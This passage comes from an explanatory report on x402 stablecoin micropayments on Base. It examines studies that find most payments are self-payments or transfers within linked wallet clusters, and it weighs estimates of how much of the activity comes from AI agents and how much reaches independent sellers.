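A group of wallets funded from one source may also be legitimate. Some companies hold wallets for their customers' agents and top them all up from a central treasury. Ling and colleagues note that this looks the same on the blockchain as the funding of a fleet that pays itself. Automatic top-ups could give such a company a refill rate near 100%, whether its customers' agents made payments often or only occasionally.

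### Time of day and lifespan

Ling and colleagues looked for signs of genuine demand in the timing of wallets' payments. An agent that works when its owner gives it a task should be busier during the owner's waking hours, while an automated script can run all night.

For each wallet with at least 50 payments, they measured the strength of its daily cycle. The calculation amounts to fitting a smooth wave that repeats every 24 hours:

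payments in an hour = average × (1 + A × cos(2π × hours since the peak / 24))

*A* is the strength of the cycle. When *A* is zero, the wallet is equally busy at all hours. *A* doesn't depend on which hour is busiest, so a customer in Tokyo and one in New York can have the same value.

The researchers compared the same three groups of payers whose retention they had measured. The table also shows what each median score would mean for a wallet that averages ten payments an hour:

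| Payers | Median strength of daily cycle | Busiest hour | Quietest hour | Active on only one day | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised services | 0.79 | 17.9 payments | 2.1 payments | 6.08% | 16 days |
| Linked groups | 0.12 | 11.2 payments | 8.8 payments | 2.09% | 48 days |
| Self-payments and closed groups | 0.08 | 10.8 payments | 9.2 payments | 2.13% | 220 days |

Payers of advertised services have a much stronger daily cycle than the other groups, though the groups overlap. A randomly chosen payer of advertised services has a stronger cycle than a randomly chosen wallet that paid itself or belonged to a closed group about 85% of the time. The figure is 78% when the comparison is with a wallet from the linked groups. Chance would give 50%.

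The researchers measured the daily rhythm of payments, but the link to people's waking hours is an inference. A very strong daily cycle can also come from a script that runs once a day at 3 a.m., or from a wallet that makes 50 payments in one afternoon and then stops. The payers of advertised services had much shorter lifespans than the other groups, so such bursts may account for part of their high score. In the linked groups, 7.4% of payers scored above 1.5, and Ling and colleagues accept that some of this traffic may reflect real human demand.

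A flat pattern doesn't prove fakery either. A mountain rescue service might have an agent that buys a rain reading every ten minutes, day and night, and it would score close to zero despite being an ordinary customer.

The lifespan results are more relevant to the refill rate. Repeated deposits can keep a wallet in use for months, but the wallets that lasted longest, like those with the highest retention, were the ones whose payments certainly went to nobody else.

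Bitquery found a wallet that paid one other wallet about three times a second and never paused for longer than a few minutes. At about seven-tenths of a cent per payment, it spent roughly $1,800 a day, so it must have started with a large balance or received more money along the way. Bitquery calls the payer an agent, but a company moving money between its own wallets could produce the same deposits and steady payments, so a refill reveals little about whether a wallet belongs to an agent.

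## Whether the money reaches an independent seller

Most x402 payments on Base appear to go to someone connected with the payer. Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of the 136.7 million payments they studied went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group. The other 15% went to a payee with no known link to the payer. The researchers inferred these links mainly from how money moved.

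### Why the usual signs of fake trading fail

George Mason University's *Self-dealing has a long history on crypto exchanges* (2024) describes research that traced wash trading, or trading with oneself, back to bitcoin's beginnings. Investigators have since learned to recognise it by several signs, but an honest AI agent may show most of them too:

| Sign of fake trading | Innocent explanation in x402 |
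|---|---|
| Constant, rapid activity | Agents are automated |
| Many identical or round amounts | A weather service charges two cents for every reading |
| Many wallets funded from one source | A company holds wallets for its customers' agents |
| Wallets that all start on the same day | A company switches on all its agents at once |
| Wallets that deal with only one partner | An agent needs only one service |

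Investigators of fake trading on exchanges can also examine prices and unfilled orders. An x402 payment is a plain transfer of USDC, so it has neither. Perfectly regular timing is still evidence of fake payments, but it is weak.

Ling and colleagues therefore looked at where the money ended up. In an ordinary sale, the payment goes to the seller. Nothing in x402 sends it back to whoever funded the buyer, so if the money goes back, someone has made a second transfer. Funding many wallets from one account can be legitimate, but it becomes suspicious when the seller those wallets pay returns its income to that account.

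### How the researchers linked wallets

The researchers mapped the x402 payments, the deposits that funded the payers, and the transfers that payees made afterwards. Starting with the payees that received the most payments, they looked up who had funded each payee's customers. If a single source had funded the customers and almost nobody else, they put the source, the customers and the payee in one cluster.

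They also linked wallets whose addresses had the same unusual ending. Addresses normally look random, and two share their last six characters only about once in 17 million pairs, so a large batch with the same ending suggests someone generated them together.

The researchers never linked wallets just because the same exchange, or the same bridge between blockchains, had funded them. Otherwise, everyone who had withdrawn USDC from Binance would have ended up in one cluster. But this rule means an operator can make wallets look unconnected by funding each one separately through an exchange.

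Grouping linked wallets by operator greatly reduces the apparent number of participants. Three operators account for more than half of the payments, a share that takes the 112 busiest wallets to reach when wallets are counted individually. Two of the operators are lnpay and t54, named after the web domains under which they advertise in Coinbase's catalogue. The third is the unknown operator behind the November 2025 self-payments.

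### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the payment is in a cluster that no money ever leaves | 29.0 million (21.20%) | $23.9 million (54.08%) |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 87.2 million (63.78%) | $7.4 million (16.82%) |
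| Unattributed | Payer and payee have no known link | 20.5 million (15.02%) | $12.8 million (29.09%) |

They classified each payment separately, so one wallet can make payments in more than one class. Suppose the weather service sets up its own group of wallets to buy its rain readings:

| Payment | Class |
|---|---|
| A wallet in the group pays itself | Fictitious |
| A wallet in the group buys a reading, and all the group's money stays inside | Fictitious |
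| A wallet in the group buys a reading, and the service later sends a few dollars to an outsider | Internal |
| A wallet in the group buys a map from an unrelated company | Unattributed |
| The cyclist's agent buys a reading | Unattributed |
| The service's owner buys a reading from a wallet funded through an exchange | Unattributed |

The last row is a fake sale that the method can't detect, so an "unattributed" payment may still be fake. Ling and colleagues never classify any payment as genuine.

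Self-payments total roughly $23 million, which is nearly all of the fictitious class and more than half of all the money x402 appeared to move on Base. A wallet holding one dollar can add a million dollars to this total by paying itself a million times. The rest of the class came from four closed clusters, whose central wallets handled $779,489 and sent none of it to outsiders.

### The lnpay and t54 payments

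The largest internal cluster belongs to lnpay. Ling and colleagues traced its money through four steps:

1. A funding wallet supplied $10,000.
2. It gave 337 other wallets $40 or $50 each.
3. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's central wallet and none to an outside seller.
4. The central wallet sent $408,848 back to the funding wallet, or 98.34% of the $415,765 it had received.

The average payment was 1.3 cents, and each wallet made about 94,000 of them. The 337 deposits add up to at least $13,480, so some of them probably reused money that had already come back. The wallets also paid each other, and of the $1,261,430 they received through x402, only $314 came from outside the group.

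These payments count as internal rather than fictitious because $6,917 didn't return to the funding wallet. Ignoring this small amount would have raised the fictitious share of payments from 21% to 44%, but the fictitious share of value by less than one percentage point.

The second-largest cluster, t54's, made 29,538,389 internal payments and 272,779 to outsiders, so fewer than one in a hundred left the cluster. The company sells x402-secure, a service that scores in real time how safe a seller is for an agent to pay, according to HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. Coinbase's catalogue lists the cluster's central wallet under x402-secure's web address.

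The evidence against t54 is weaker than the evidence against lnpay. Besides the shared source of funds, Ling and colleagues rely on two signs. First, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day, but this could also happen if one large customer started using the service. Second, t54 advertises the central wallet under its own domain, but an honest seller would do that too. The researchers don't report that t54, like lnpay, returned its income to the source.

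### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues subtracted the fictitious payments from the $44.1 million total to find the most that independent buyers could have spent. This leaves $20.3 million, including $7.4 million in internal payments that might be for real business. Without those, the maximum is $12.8 million.

The lower figure is $187,861, or about $671 a day over the study period. This is the part of the $12.8 million that went to services listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue. Listed services took in $13.3 million through x402, so only 1.4% of that income came from payers with no known link to them.

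The other $12.6 million or so in unattributed payments went to payees outside the catalogue. Some may be real businesses, since a company that sells data to a few known partners has little reason to advertise, and a service that closed before the researchers copied the catalogue in June 2026 might not be in it. The true figure could be well above $187,861. It could also be lower, because some of the apparently independent buyers may have been sellers using wallets the researchers failed to link.

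More analysis of the ledger can't distinguish a payment by the cyclist's agent from one by a wallet that the weather service's owner funded through an exchange, because the two look the same there. Researchers would need records from outside the blockchain, such as exchanges' customer files or sellers' server logs. Signed delivery receipts would help less, because a company that buys from itself can sign its own receipts.

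Ling and colleagues tried to estimate how many of the unattributed payers were artificial. Seven people independently reviewed the behaviour of 500 wallets and reached a clear majority verdict on 438, judging 280 artificial and 158 genuine. The researchers used these verdicts to train three statistical models and applied them to the 457,400 unattributed payers. The models, by majority vote, classified 87.82% of these payers as behaving like artificial ones.

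The researchers kept this result out of their main findings because the reviewers may have mistaken honest automation for fakery. The result also looks too high. In testing, each model caught only 84% to 85% of the wallets that the reviewers had judged artificial, so the models should have flagged only about 85% of the unattributed payers even if all of them were artificial. The higher result suggests that these payers differ from the test sample. Many wallets on Base were active on only one day, which leaves little behaviour to judge.

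### Why someone might inflate the count

The website x402scan ranks services by the number of payments they complete, according to Ling and colleagues. Envio's *x402stats* describes another public dashboard with leaderboards of services and facilitators. A high ranking could attract customers or investors. The appeal of several crypto tokens also depends partly on x402 activity, so their holders may benefit when the count rises.

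Inflating the count can also be cheap. Ling and colleagues estimate that lnpay's 31.6 million payments cost a net $6,917. A fee of a tenth of a cent per payment would have added about $31,600.

Ling and colleagues call the payment count a "Goodhart metric", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Ranking services by dollars wouldn't solve the problem, because self-payments made up more than half the dollar total. Ranking them by number of buyers would be somewhat better, but lnpay's group had 337 wallets that would each count as a buyer.

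Nobody has shown that lnpay or t54 made these payments to climb a ranking, despite the incentive to do so. The study makes no claim about what any operator intended.

### What the operators could reply

Coinbase, Chainalysis, lnpay and t54 don't appear to have responded publicly to the study. Their best reply would probably be that the money can return to where it started even when the customers are real.

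Suppose lnpay has 337 customers who pay it by card. It gives each customer's agent a wallet and tops them all up from one account. Whenever an agent uses a service, its wallet pays lnpay's central wallet, and lnpay returns the money to the funding account for the next top-up. The ledger would look much as it does now, but every payment would be for real work done for a paying customer. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page for its "AIsa Payment Gateway" as an example of this kind of funding.

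No one has published evidence that lnpay works this way, and the timing of its payments gives some reason for doubt. Payers of advertised services had a median daily cycle score of 0.79, while lnpay scored 0.01 and t54 scored 0.03, meaning their traffic was almost the same at every hour. Customers spread across many time zones could also produce a flat total, so the timing is not conclusive.

A similar defence could apply to t54. If agents check a seller's safety before each purchase, every payment to t54 may correspond to a real purchase elsewhere. The shared funding could come from a company that runs agents for many users.

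Ling and colleagues answer that such payments would still be internal bookkeeping. A card processor makes many entries in its own accounts, but nobody counts each one as a sale by an independent shop. This is a good answer when counting the separate businesses that trade through x402, but a weaker one when measuring how much work agents are paying for, because internal entries could record plenty of that work.

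EconoTimes made much the same point in October, noting that the classes neither prove an intention to mislead nor rule out a real business. The wording of the study's summary is less careful. It describes 84.98% of payments as "operators settling among their own addresses", but the study's definition of an internal payment leaves open whether one entity controls the cluster.

### How reliable the 85% figure is

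Ling and colleagues tested how much the result depends on weak links between wallets. The three largest internal clusters, belonging to lnpay, t54 and an operator called ainalyst, account for 51.18% of all payments, and each has at least two signs of a connection by the researchers' standard. The smaller clusters may rest on shared funding alone. If all of these are independent, the combined fictitious and internal share falls from 84.98% to 72.38%.

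The researchers also removed lnpay and t54 one at a time, but not together. The last two rows of this table extend their calculation:

| Treated as independent | Fictitious or internal share that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 84.98% |
| Clusters that may rest on shared funding alone | 72.38% |
| t54 | 63.37% |
| lnpay | 61.90% |
| lnpay and t54 | 40.29% |
| All internal clusters | 21.20% |

The claim that most payments stayed within linked groups therefore holds if the finding about either lnpay or t54 is wrong, but not if both are. Both being wrong seems unlikely, because the evidence on lnpay's returned money is strong. If the payments from t54 and the weaker clusters were all independent, the share within linked groups would be about 51%.

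The range of 72.38% to 84.98% covers only the possibility that the researchers linked too many wallets. If they missed some links, the true share could be higher than 85%.

The classification also covers only Base, and only until 23 June 2026. On Solana, Ling and colleagues found that one source had provided the first funds for 57% of payers and that a single payee received 65% of the payments. But they didn't sort Solana payments into the same classes.

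The result would still matter if Chainalysis had left self-payments out of the 138.5 million that Ishtiaque reports, because about 80% of the other payments in Ling and colleagues' data were made within a cluster.

### Other estimates of artificial payments

Many of the other estimates come from the analytics firm Artemis. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a filter, built by Artemis analyst Lucas Shin, that flags wallets which repeatedly pay themselves or move money in circles. Artemis doesn't publish the detailed rules because operators could use them to avoid detection, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed*. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results.

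Bankless' *x402 V2 and the road to agentic commerce* reports that, around the release of x402's second version in December 2025, Artemis considered 47% of all x402 payments to date illegitimate. Four Pillars' article on Polygon gives an average of 63.94% for the 91 days to 7 February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90.21%.

Artemis's figures also suggest that the artificial share fell over the winter. Galaxy Research reported that it had been below 50% since early December. *Where you at, x402?* (Jun, 2026) reports that it had dropped to the 20% range by mid-January, and Four Pillars' *Agentic x402 A to Z* reports that it later fell below 10%. But the number of real payments had also fallen by February.

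The improvement began around the same time as the December surge in payments from lnpay and t54. Ling and colleagues classify almost all of those two operators' payments as internal, so Artemis's filter probably let many of them through.

Visa's adjusted total supports the same conclusion. It includes 109.6 million payments that passed Artemis's filter by April 2026. Ling and colleagues' unattributed payments on Base, plus every payment they found on Solana, come to only 70 million by June. Visa's total must therefore include tens of millions of payments that Ling and colleagues would call fictitious or internal, unless it started from a much wider set of payments.

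The two sources are closer on dollar value. Visa's adjusted total was $15.0 million, and The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later total of $19 million. Both are below Ling and colleagues' maximum of $20.3 million, though the Visa figures include other blockchains.

CryptoRank reports that in December 2025 Artemis counted more than $335 million in x402 payments and considered 81% of that artificial. This would leave about $64 million in real payments, over four times the adjusted total that Visa published for a later date. A cumulative total can't shrink unless someone changes what it includes, so Artemis has evidently changed its method.

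Comparing figures for a single 30-day period avoids some of these problems. Levine found about $3 million in x402 payments on the blockchain for one such period, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. Bloomberg had reported $24 million for the same period. ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the dates as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Bloomberg's figure came from the x402 website and nearly matches the outdated figure the site still showed in June.

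Hodge used simpler tests for TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.6 million, remained. These tests can wrongly exclude or include sellers. They would remove an honest weather service with nine customers but keep lnpay, whose central wallet had at least 337 payers.

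Copper's *Opening Bell* (2026), a newsletter from a digital-asset company, also concluded that most x402 activity was manufactured. It attributed 44% of a $52 million total, or about $23 million, to wallets on Base that paid themselves during one month. This matches the amount in Ling and colleagues' data.

Copper then put genuine payments on Base at around $29 million. This seems to be a mistake, because $29 million is the total for Base and Solana together ($52 million minus $23 million). Removing self-payments from Ling and colleagues' figures leaves about $21 million on Base, which still includes lnpay and t54. Copper describes the genuine machine economy as worth "a few million dollars".

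*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), an academic survey with data to 1 September 2026, examined a much smaller sample, payments through a single x402 contract on Base. It found 432,913 payments worth $130,171. Most of that money moved in one day of circular transfers. At least 42% of that day's money went to addresses that passed on 95% or more of what they received. This test is less strict than Ling and colleagues' because it doesn't require the money to return to its source. It would also flag a weather service that sends each day's income to an exchange.

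## How many of the payers are AI agents

Nobody knows how many of the wallets that pay through x402 belong to AI agents. In the most direct estimate, Hodge of TRM Labs attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money in apparently commercial x402 payments to agents. The estimate depends on assumptions about how an agent shops, some of which are doubtful.

Whether the payer is an agent is a separate question from whether the seller is independent. All four combinations are possible:

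| | Independent seller | Seller linked to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent pays | The tour-planning agent buys a rain reading | The weather service runs an AI agent that buys the service's own readings |
| Script pays | A farmer's script buys a rain reading at six every morning | The weather service's script buys the service's own readings |

AI agents could therefore have made some of the 85% of payments that Ling and colleagues traced to linked wallets, and scripts could have made many of the other 15%.

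### Automation and AI

The farmer's script sends the same request every morning, while the tour-planning agent works out that the route crosses a pass, decides it needs the summit reading and chooses a service. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a literature review, makes roughly the same distinction, covering only systems whose reasoning, planning or decision-making goes beyond hard-coded rules.

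Having a wallet doesn't make a program an AI agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that access to a wallet lets a program pay without waiting for a person's approval, but doesn't make it more intelligent.

Some purchases are hard to classify. The farmer could ask an AI model to write the script, which then buys readings for a year without the model. A company could have a model write its morning weather report but hard-code the data purchase. No model decides on the individual purchases in either case, though the company might reasonably call its whole system an agent.

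The ledger can't show whether an AI model, a timer or a person made a payment, because a wallet's secret key produces the same kind of signature for all three. Hodge points out that scheduled jobs and load tests, which check how much traffic a service can handle, leave the same record as an agent. Even a complete list of wallet owners wouldn't show which payments came from agents, because a developer can run an agent and a script from one wallet.

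### The case for counting every payment

The argument for counting every payment as an agent's is that Coinbase built x402 for agents, and the protocol's design gives this some support. No person would approve a two-cent payment three times a second, and a business that needs thousands of readings from one service can often open an account instead. x402 is more useful to software that finds a new seller in the middle of a task. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on privacy, describes the typical client as an autonomous AI agent.

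Most of this is evidence that the payers are software, but not that they are AI. Dune calls its dataset "agentic payments" but describes them as machine-to-machine payments, which would include the farmer's script. People also have reasons to use the protocol. Levine notes that it lets "a developer or agent" try a tool once without a subscription. Firecrawl, for example, collects web pages for a cent per query.

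Bitquery acknowledges that a ledger doesn't record whether an AI is behind a wallet, but it still classifies 71% of August's 18.3 million signed payments on five blockchains as agent payments, on the reasoning that people move dollars while agents move fractions of a cent. A low price is a fair way to tell software from a shopper at a checkout, but the farmer's script pays low prices too. A slightly lower cut-off would also have excluded about 5.7 million of the roughly 13 million agent payments, which were for exactly one cent and all on Polygon.

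### The TRM Labs estimate

TRM competes with Chainalysis and may benefit if customers doubt Chainalysis's figures. But Hodge published on 9 September, five weeks before the Chainalysis report, so wasn't responding to it. TRM also has a reason to present agents as important. Hodge ends the article by arguing that agentic commerce will need "agentic compliance", which is close to what TRM already sells.

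Hodge's screens for self-payments, bulk payments and sellers with few buyers left $25.62 million of the $52.7 million that had moved in 198.9 million settlements. Two tests then estimated how much of this came from agents:

| Condition | Permissive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator submitted the payments | Required | Required |
| The payer's average payment was below a dollar | Required | Required |
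| The amounts varied | Required | Required |
| The pattern continued for months | – | Required |
| The payer was in a public agent registry or paid more than one seller | – | Required |
| **Share of the $25.62 million** | **7.5%** | **0.6%** |
| **Approximate value** | **$1.9 million** | **$154,000** |

As a share of the full $52.7 million, the range is about 0.3% to 3.6%.

Hodge also reports that agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That would total $80,000 to $176,000 over the 16 months since May 2025, so the monthly figure is probably based on the strict test. The permissive total averages about $120,000 a month.

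Hodge considers most of the rest of the $25.62 million to be ordinary automation, such as a script that calls one service repeatedly. Of the money that went to identifiable sellers on Base in late 2025, much was spent on speculation, probably minting meme tokens, and on one AI analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026. AI services became prominent again in the middle of the year through a router, an intermediary for agents' payments.

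The percentages are shares of the money paid. Hodge doesn't say how many payers passed either test or how many payments they made. The payers that passed the permissive test averaged less than a dollar per payment, so they must have made more than 1.9 million payments, or about 1% of the 198.9 million. If they averaged five cents, they made about 38 million, or 19%, so it would be a mistake to apply the 7.5% to Chainalysis's 138.5 million payments.

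### Errors in both directions

The requirement that amounts vary is the most doubtful. Under x402's fixed-price scheme the seller sets the price, so how much an agent's payments vary depends heavily on what the seller offers. The cyclist's agent fails both tests if it buys only two-cent rain readings. Ling and colleagues give a similar example of a genuine agent that pays a tenth of a cent for every call to the same service.

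Hodge acknowledges that this choice may undercount agents, because many could have a single purpose. So the 7.5% isn't a maximum, even though Hodge describes the permissive test as including anything that could plausibly be an agent.

The other conditions exclude some agents too:

- An agent that buys market reports at five dollars each has too high an average payment.
- An agent that works on one project for a week doesn't last long enough for the strict test.
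- An agent that reaches 20 services through a router may appear to pay only one seller.

A script with no AI model could pass the strict test, so the 0.6% is not a minimum either. The farmer's script, for example, would meet every condition if it bought two-cent rain readings from one service and five-cent forecasts from another for six months.

The longest-lived payers in Ling and colleagues' data paid themselves or belonged to closed groups, so requiring months of activity may even favour the wrong wallets. Hodge's screens would remove the self-payments but could let through a large fleet like lnpay's.

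Two cases in Bitquery's data show how much the choice of rule matters. The one-cent payments on Polygon count as agent payments under Bitquery's price rule, but Hodge would classify their payers as scripts because the amount never changed. On Base, the wallet that pays another wallet three times a second has used 183,820 different prices. It could be an AI agent buying a service that charges by use, or a simple program that generates amounts.

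Hodge's screen for bulk payments would probably exclude that Base wallet. The wallet spends about $54,000 a month, roughly five times the most Hodge attributes to all agents combined in a month. If an AI model controls it, the strict estimate is far too low for the summer of 2026.

Hodge's conclusion that most x402 volume "is not agentic" goes further than the evidence supports. Most of the money came from payers that failed tests for agent-like behaviour, or from payments that didn't look like commerce, but an agent can fail those tests and can also pay its own operator.

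### Registered agents

The strict test relies partly on ERC-8004, also called EIP-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on Base a few days later. Registering an agent creates a blockchain token that can link to a file describing the agent and its services. Anyone can register without proving that an AI model is involved. Hodge notes that most participants haven't registered and that nobody verifies the ownership claims of those who have.

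Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, including 40,591 on Base. They found 16,892 x402 buyers on Base over the previous 30 days, so registered identities outnumbered buyers there by more than two to one. But they measured the two groups separately and didn't check how many wallets belonged to both.

The researchers examined 605 wallets linked to registered identities that offer tools for AI models to use. Of these, 445 had sent at least one transaction in 2026, but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove an agent initiated it. The check would also miss most x402 purchases, because it looked for transactions that the wallets sent themselves, and a facilitator sends most x402 transactions for the buyer.

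In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Of the 50,985 registrations on Base, only 15% had a valid file that listed at least one service, 37% had no link to a file, and 3.2% advertised support for x402. Their total for Base is higher than Jin and colleagues' later total, so the two studies must have counted registrations differently.

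The registry is also better for finding sellers than buyers, because it lists the wallet where an agent receives money. The tour-planning agent only buys things, so it has little reason to list a wallet there. Even if it did, it could still pay from a different one.

Even for sellers, Xiong and colleagues could match a payment to an agent only when it went directly to a wallet registered by that agent alone. The median agent on Base with at least one such payment received 70 cents. Other payments went through a shared escrow contract, which later paid the providers at addresses that matched none of the registered wallets.

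The registry also lets customers rate agents, but 93.8% of the 3,073 reviewers on Base had made no USDC payment of the type x402 uses during the study period. Unless those reviewers paid from other wallets, they weren't x402 customers of the agents they rated.

### Records that could identify an agent

Better evidence would have to come from outside the ledger:

| Record | Who would hold it | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
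|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identity | The agent's platform and the seller | Which registered agent made the request | Whether an AI model chose the purchase |
| Platform log | The company that runs the agent | The model's steps before the payment | How many agents use other platforms |
| Request log | The seller and the facilitator | What the payer asked for and when | Whether a script sent the request |

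Companies are already developing signed identities for agents. Visa describes several new standards for how agents communicate and prove who they are, including the Trusted Agent Protocol for card payments. A registry entry shows only that someone registered an agent, while a signature on each request would tie a particular purchase to that agent. The agent's owner could still use the same identity for a script.

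Platform logs would be the most useful evidence. A company that hosts both the model and the payment tool could match each payment to the model's request for it. It could then tell whether a tour-planning agent chose to buy a rain reading or a developer had hard-coded the purchase.

Request logs contain less about the decision but could cover far more payments. According to *Hardening x402*, each payment request gives the seller and the facilitator the item's web address, a description and a reason. A series of varied requests that followed the steps of a task would suggest an agent, while the same request every morning would suggest a script. Coinbase handled 64% of the payments in Ling and colleagues' data, so its logs could cover most of the activity on Base if it kept these details.

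The estimates by Hodge, Ling and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Bitquery rely on public ledgers, catalogues and registries, not on these private records. Raw logs may contain personal information, the main subject of *Hardening x402*, but a platform could publish monthly totals without releasing the logs. Even one platform's count of purchases requested by a model would give a firm minimum for payments by AI agents.

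## What is bought and which sellers earn

According to Chainalysis, agents use x402 mainly to pay for AI models, live data and search, and tools that check code. Few sellers in Coinbase's catalogue have earned much. Ling and colleagues traced the catalogue's listings on Base to 811 payee addresses. By June 2026, 624 of these had received a payment, and their median total income was $3.96.

### What the payments buy

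Inference is the largest category in the Chainalysis report, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily. The table shows what a customer gets in each category and the share of its payments that came from American and Chinese wallets:

| Category | What the customer gets | US wallets | Chinese wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | An answer or a piece of code from an AI model | 88.1% | 0.1% |
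| Data and search | Prices, news summaries, academic papers | 23.2% | – |
| Financial intelligence and market data | Market data and analysis | – | 46.7% |
| Code auditing | A report on security flaws in a program | – | About 90% |

Grigera Naón describes agents that buy such services partway through a job, for example by asking a more capable model for help. The agent planning Saturday's tour could buy the rain reading, then pay a stronger model to compare two routes over the pass.

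The 88.1% is the American share of inference payments, not the share of all payments that went on inference. The table's percentages don't show how many payments were made for each service. If agents made 1,000 inference payments and 100 code auditing payments, Chinese wallets would have made one of the inference payments and about 90 of the auditing payments. Every percentage in the table would stay the same if there were a million inference payments and still only 100 auditing payments.

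Press coverage of the report does not break down the 138.5 million payments by category, but FintecDaily's ranking allows one conclusion. American wallets made 88.1% of inference payments and 23.2% of data and search payments, which average 55.65%. If inference payments outnumber data and search payments, American wallets must therefore have made more than 55% of the two categories combined.

The coverage also doesn't explain how Chainalysis categorized payments. The ledger doesn't record what a payer bought, so the firm probably identified each payee and categorized all payments to that payee by what it sells. That would fit the code auditing category, where most payments went to a single service, AgentLISA.

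This method works well for a company that sells only weather data. It is less reliable for a platform that sells AI answers and web searches through the same address, and it lets one large operator dominate a category. The lnpay operation's central wallet received 31.6 million payments from its own linked wallets. Whichever category included lnpay would grow by that many payments, and the category's country shares would depend largely on where Chainalysis placed lnpay's 337 payers. Payments from a wallet to itself buy nothing, so they don't belong in any category.

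### A code audit and a one-cent web search

A customer's agent sends AgentLISA the code of a blockchain program, pays in USDC for a single audit and gets back a report, according to FintecDaily. A developer who needs two audits a year might prefer this to a subscription.

The tour-planning agent could also pay Firecrawl one cent to search for notices about roadworks on the pass and return the pages that mention them. At that price, Firecrawl takes in $10 for every 1,000 queries.

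FintecDaily suggests, as example prices, two cents for an answer from an AI model and eight cents for generating code. These don't come from a named seller, but they are in the range where Chainalysis found most payments.

### How far to trust the countries

The coverage doesn't explain how Chainalysis assigned wallets to countries. For its *Q1 2026 Global Crypto Adoption Index*, competitor TRM Labs takes the transactions of exchanges and similar businesses, removes institutional customers and divides the rest by the location of each company's website visitors. If an exchange handled $100 million for ordinary customers and 12% of its web visitors were in Canada, the index would credit Canada with $12 million.

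This gives a rough total for a country but doesn't show which country any individual wallet belongs to. It also assumes that visitors from different countries trade similar amounts. A trader in Shanghai who connects through a server in Singapore would add to Singapore's share.

Chainalysis may use a different method, such as looking at which exchange first funded a wallet, but that is weak evidence of which country an agent's wallet belongs to. Coinbase is American but has customers in other countries, and a Japanese developer who uses Amazon's payment service also gets a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy. If Chainalysis relied on the wallet provider or the exchange, it would probably overstate the American share.

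Intermediaries can also hide who is buying. If one of the Chinese proxy services that Chainalysis described in November paid for American AI models through x402, the ledger would show the service's wallet and not its customers, so a thousand users in China could appear as one buyer elsewhere.

Small errors can't explain the gap between 88.1% and 0.1%. For the true American share of inference payments to be 50%, Chainalysis would have to have wrongly placed about 38 of every 100 payments in the United States. But misplacing even a few wallets could have a large effect, because a small number of payers make most of the payments. In Ling and colleagues' data, one wallet made 8.44% of all x402 payments on Base.

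The Chinese share of code auditing is less informative because it depends mostly on AgentLISA's customers, and one busy company could account for many of those payments. It is weak evidence that Chinese developers in general buy more audits.

FintecDaily sees a division between American agents that pay to produce things and Chinese agents that pay for analysis. It also considers the 88.1% consistent with the strong position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the 88.1% is about buyers, and a developer in Germany can use the same American models, so the sellers' strength doesn't explain why so few buyers appear to be outside the United States.

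### From 25,163 listings to 249 sellers

Ling and colleagues copied Coinbase's catalogue, the Bazaar, in June 2026. Each listing gives the web address of a service and the blockchain address that receives its payments. The researchers compared these payee addresses with the ledger to find out which ones had earned anything:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
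| Different payee addresses | 811 |
| Addresses that received at least one payment | 624 |
| Addresses that earned at least $1 | 423 |
| Addresses that earned at least $5 | 291 |
| Addresses that earned at least $10 | 249 |
| Addresses that earned at least $50 | 134 |
| Addresses that earned at least $100 | 97 |

The Base catalogue had 25,163 listings but only 811 sellers, mostly because two sources produced listings in bulk from templates. One, lowpaymentfee.com, had 10,035 listings, and the other, orbisapi.com, had 9,461. Together they made up 77.48% of the catalogue but earned only about $2,234, or 11 cents per listing. The remaining 5,667 listings belonged to 809 addresses, about seven each.

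About three-quarters of the addresses had received a payment, though a single test purchase by a seller from their own service is enough to count. Of the 624, 201 earned less than a dollar. The median seller earned $3.96, as much as Firecrawl earns from 396 queries.

Even these figures may slightly overstate what sellers earn through x402, because they include income from other sources. When Ling and colleagues counted only x402 payments, the number of sellers with at least $10 in income fell from 249 to 234.

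The addresses that listed the most services did not earn the most. None of the ten addresses with at least 100 services each earned $100,000, and the six addresses that earned more than that advertised at most 58 services each.

Most of the largest earners, such as lnpay, were the centres of linked groups of wallets. Sellers whose money came from apparently unconnected buyers ranked lowest. All listed services together took in $187,861 from such buyers, an average of about $800 for each of the 234 sellers.

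That is hard to reconcile with FintecDaily's suggestion that agents have moved on to renting processors by the hour and buying data in bulk. If they had done so through the catalogue by June, some independent sellers should have had large incomes. Agents may have made such purchases later, or from sellers outside the catalogue.

### Which services were still running

When Ling and colleagues tested the 910 hosts in the Base listings, many of those that didn't ask for payment still replied:

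| Result | Hosts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replied with a demand for payment | 474 | 52.1% |
| Replied without a demand for payment | 331 | 36.4% |
| Didn't reply | 105 | 11.5% |

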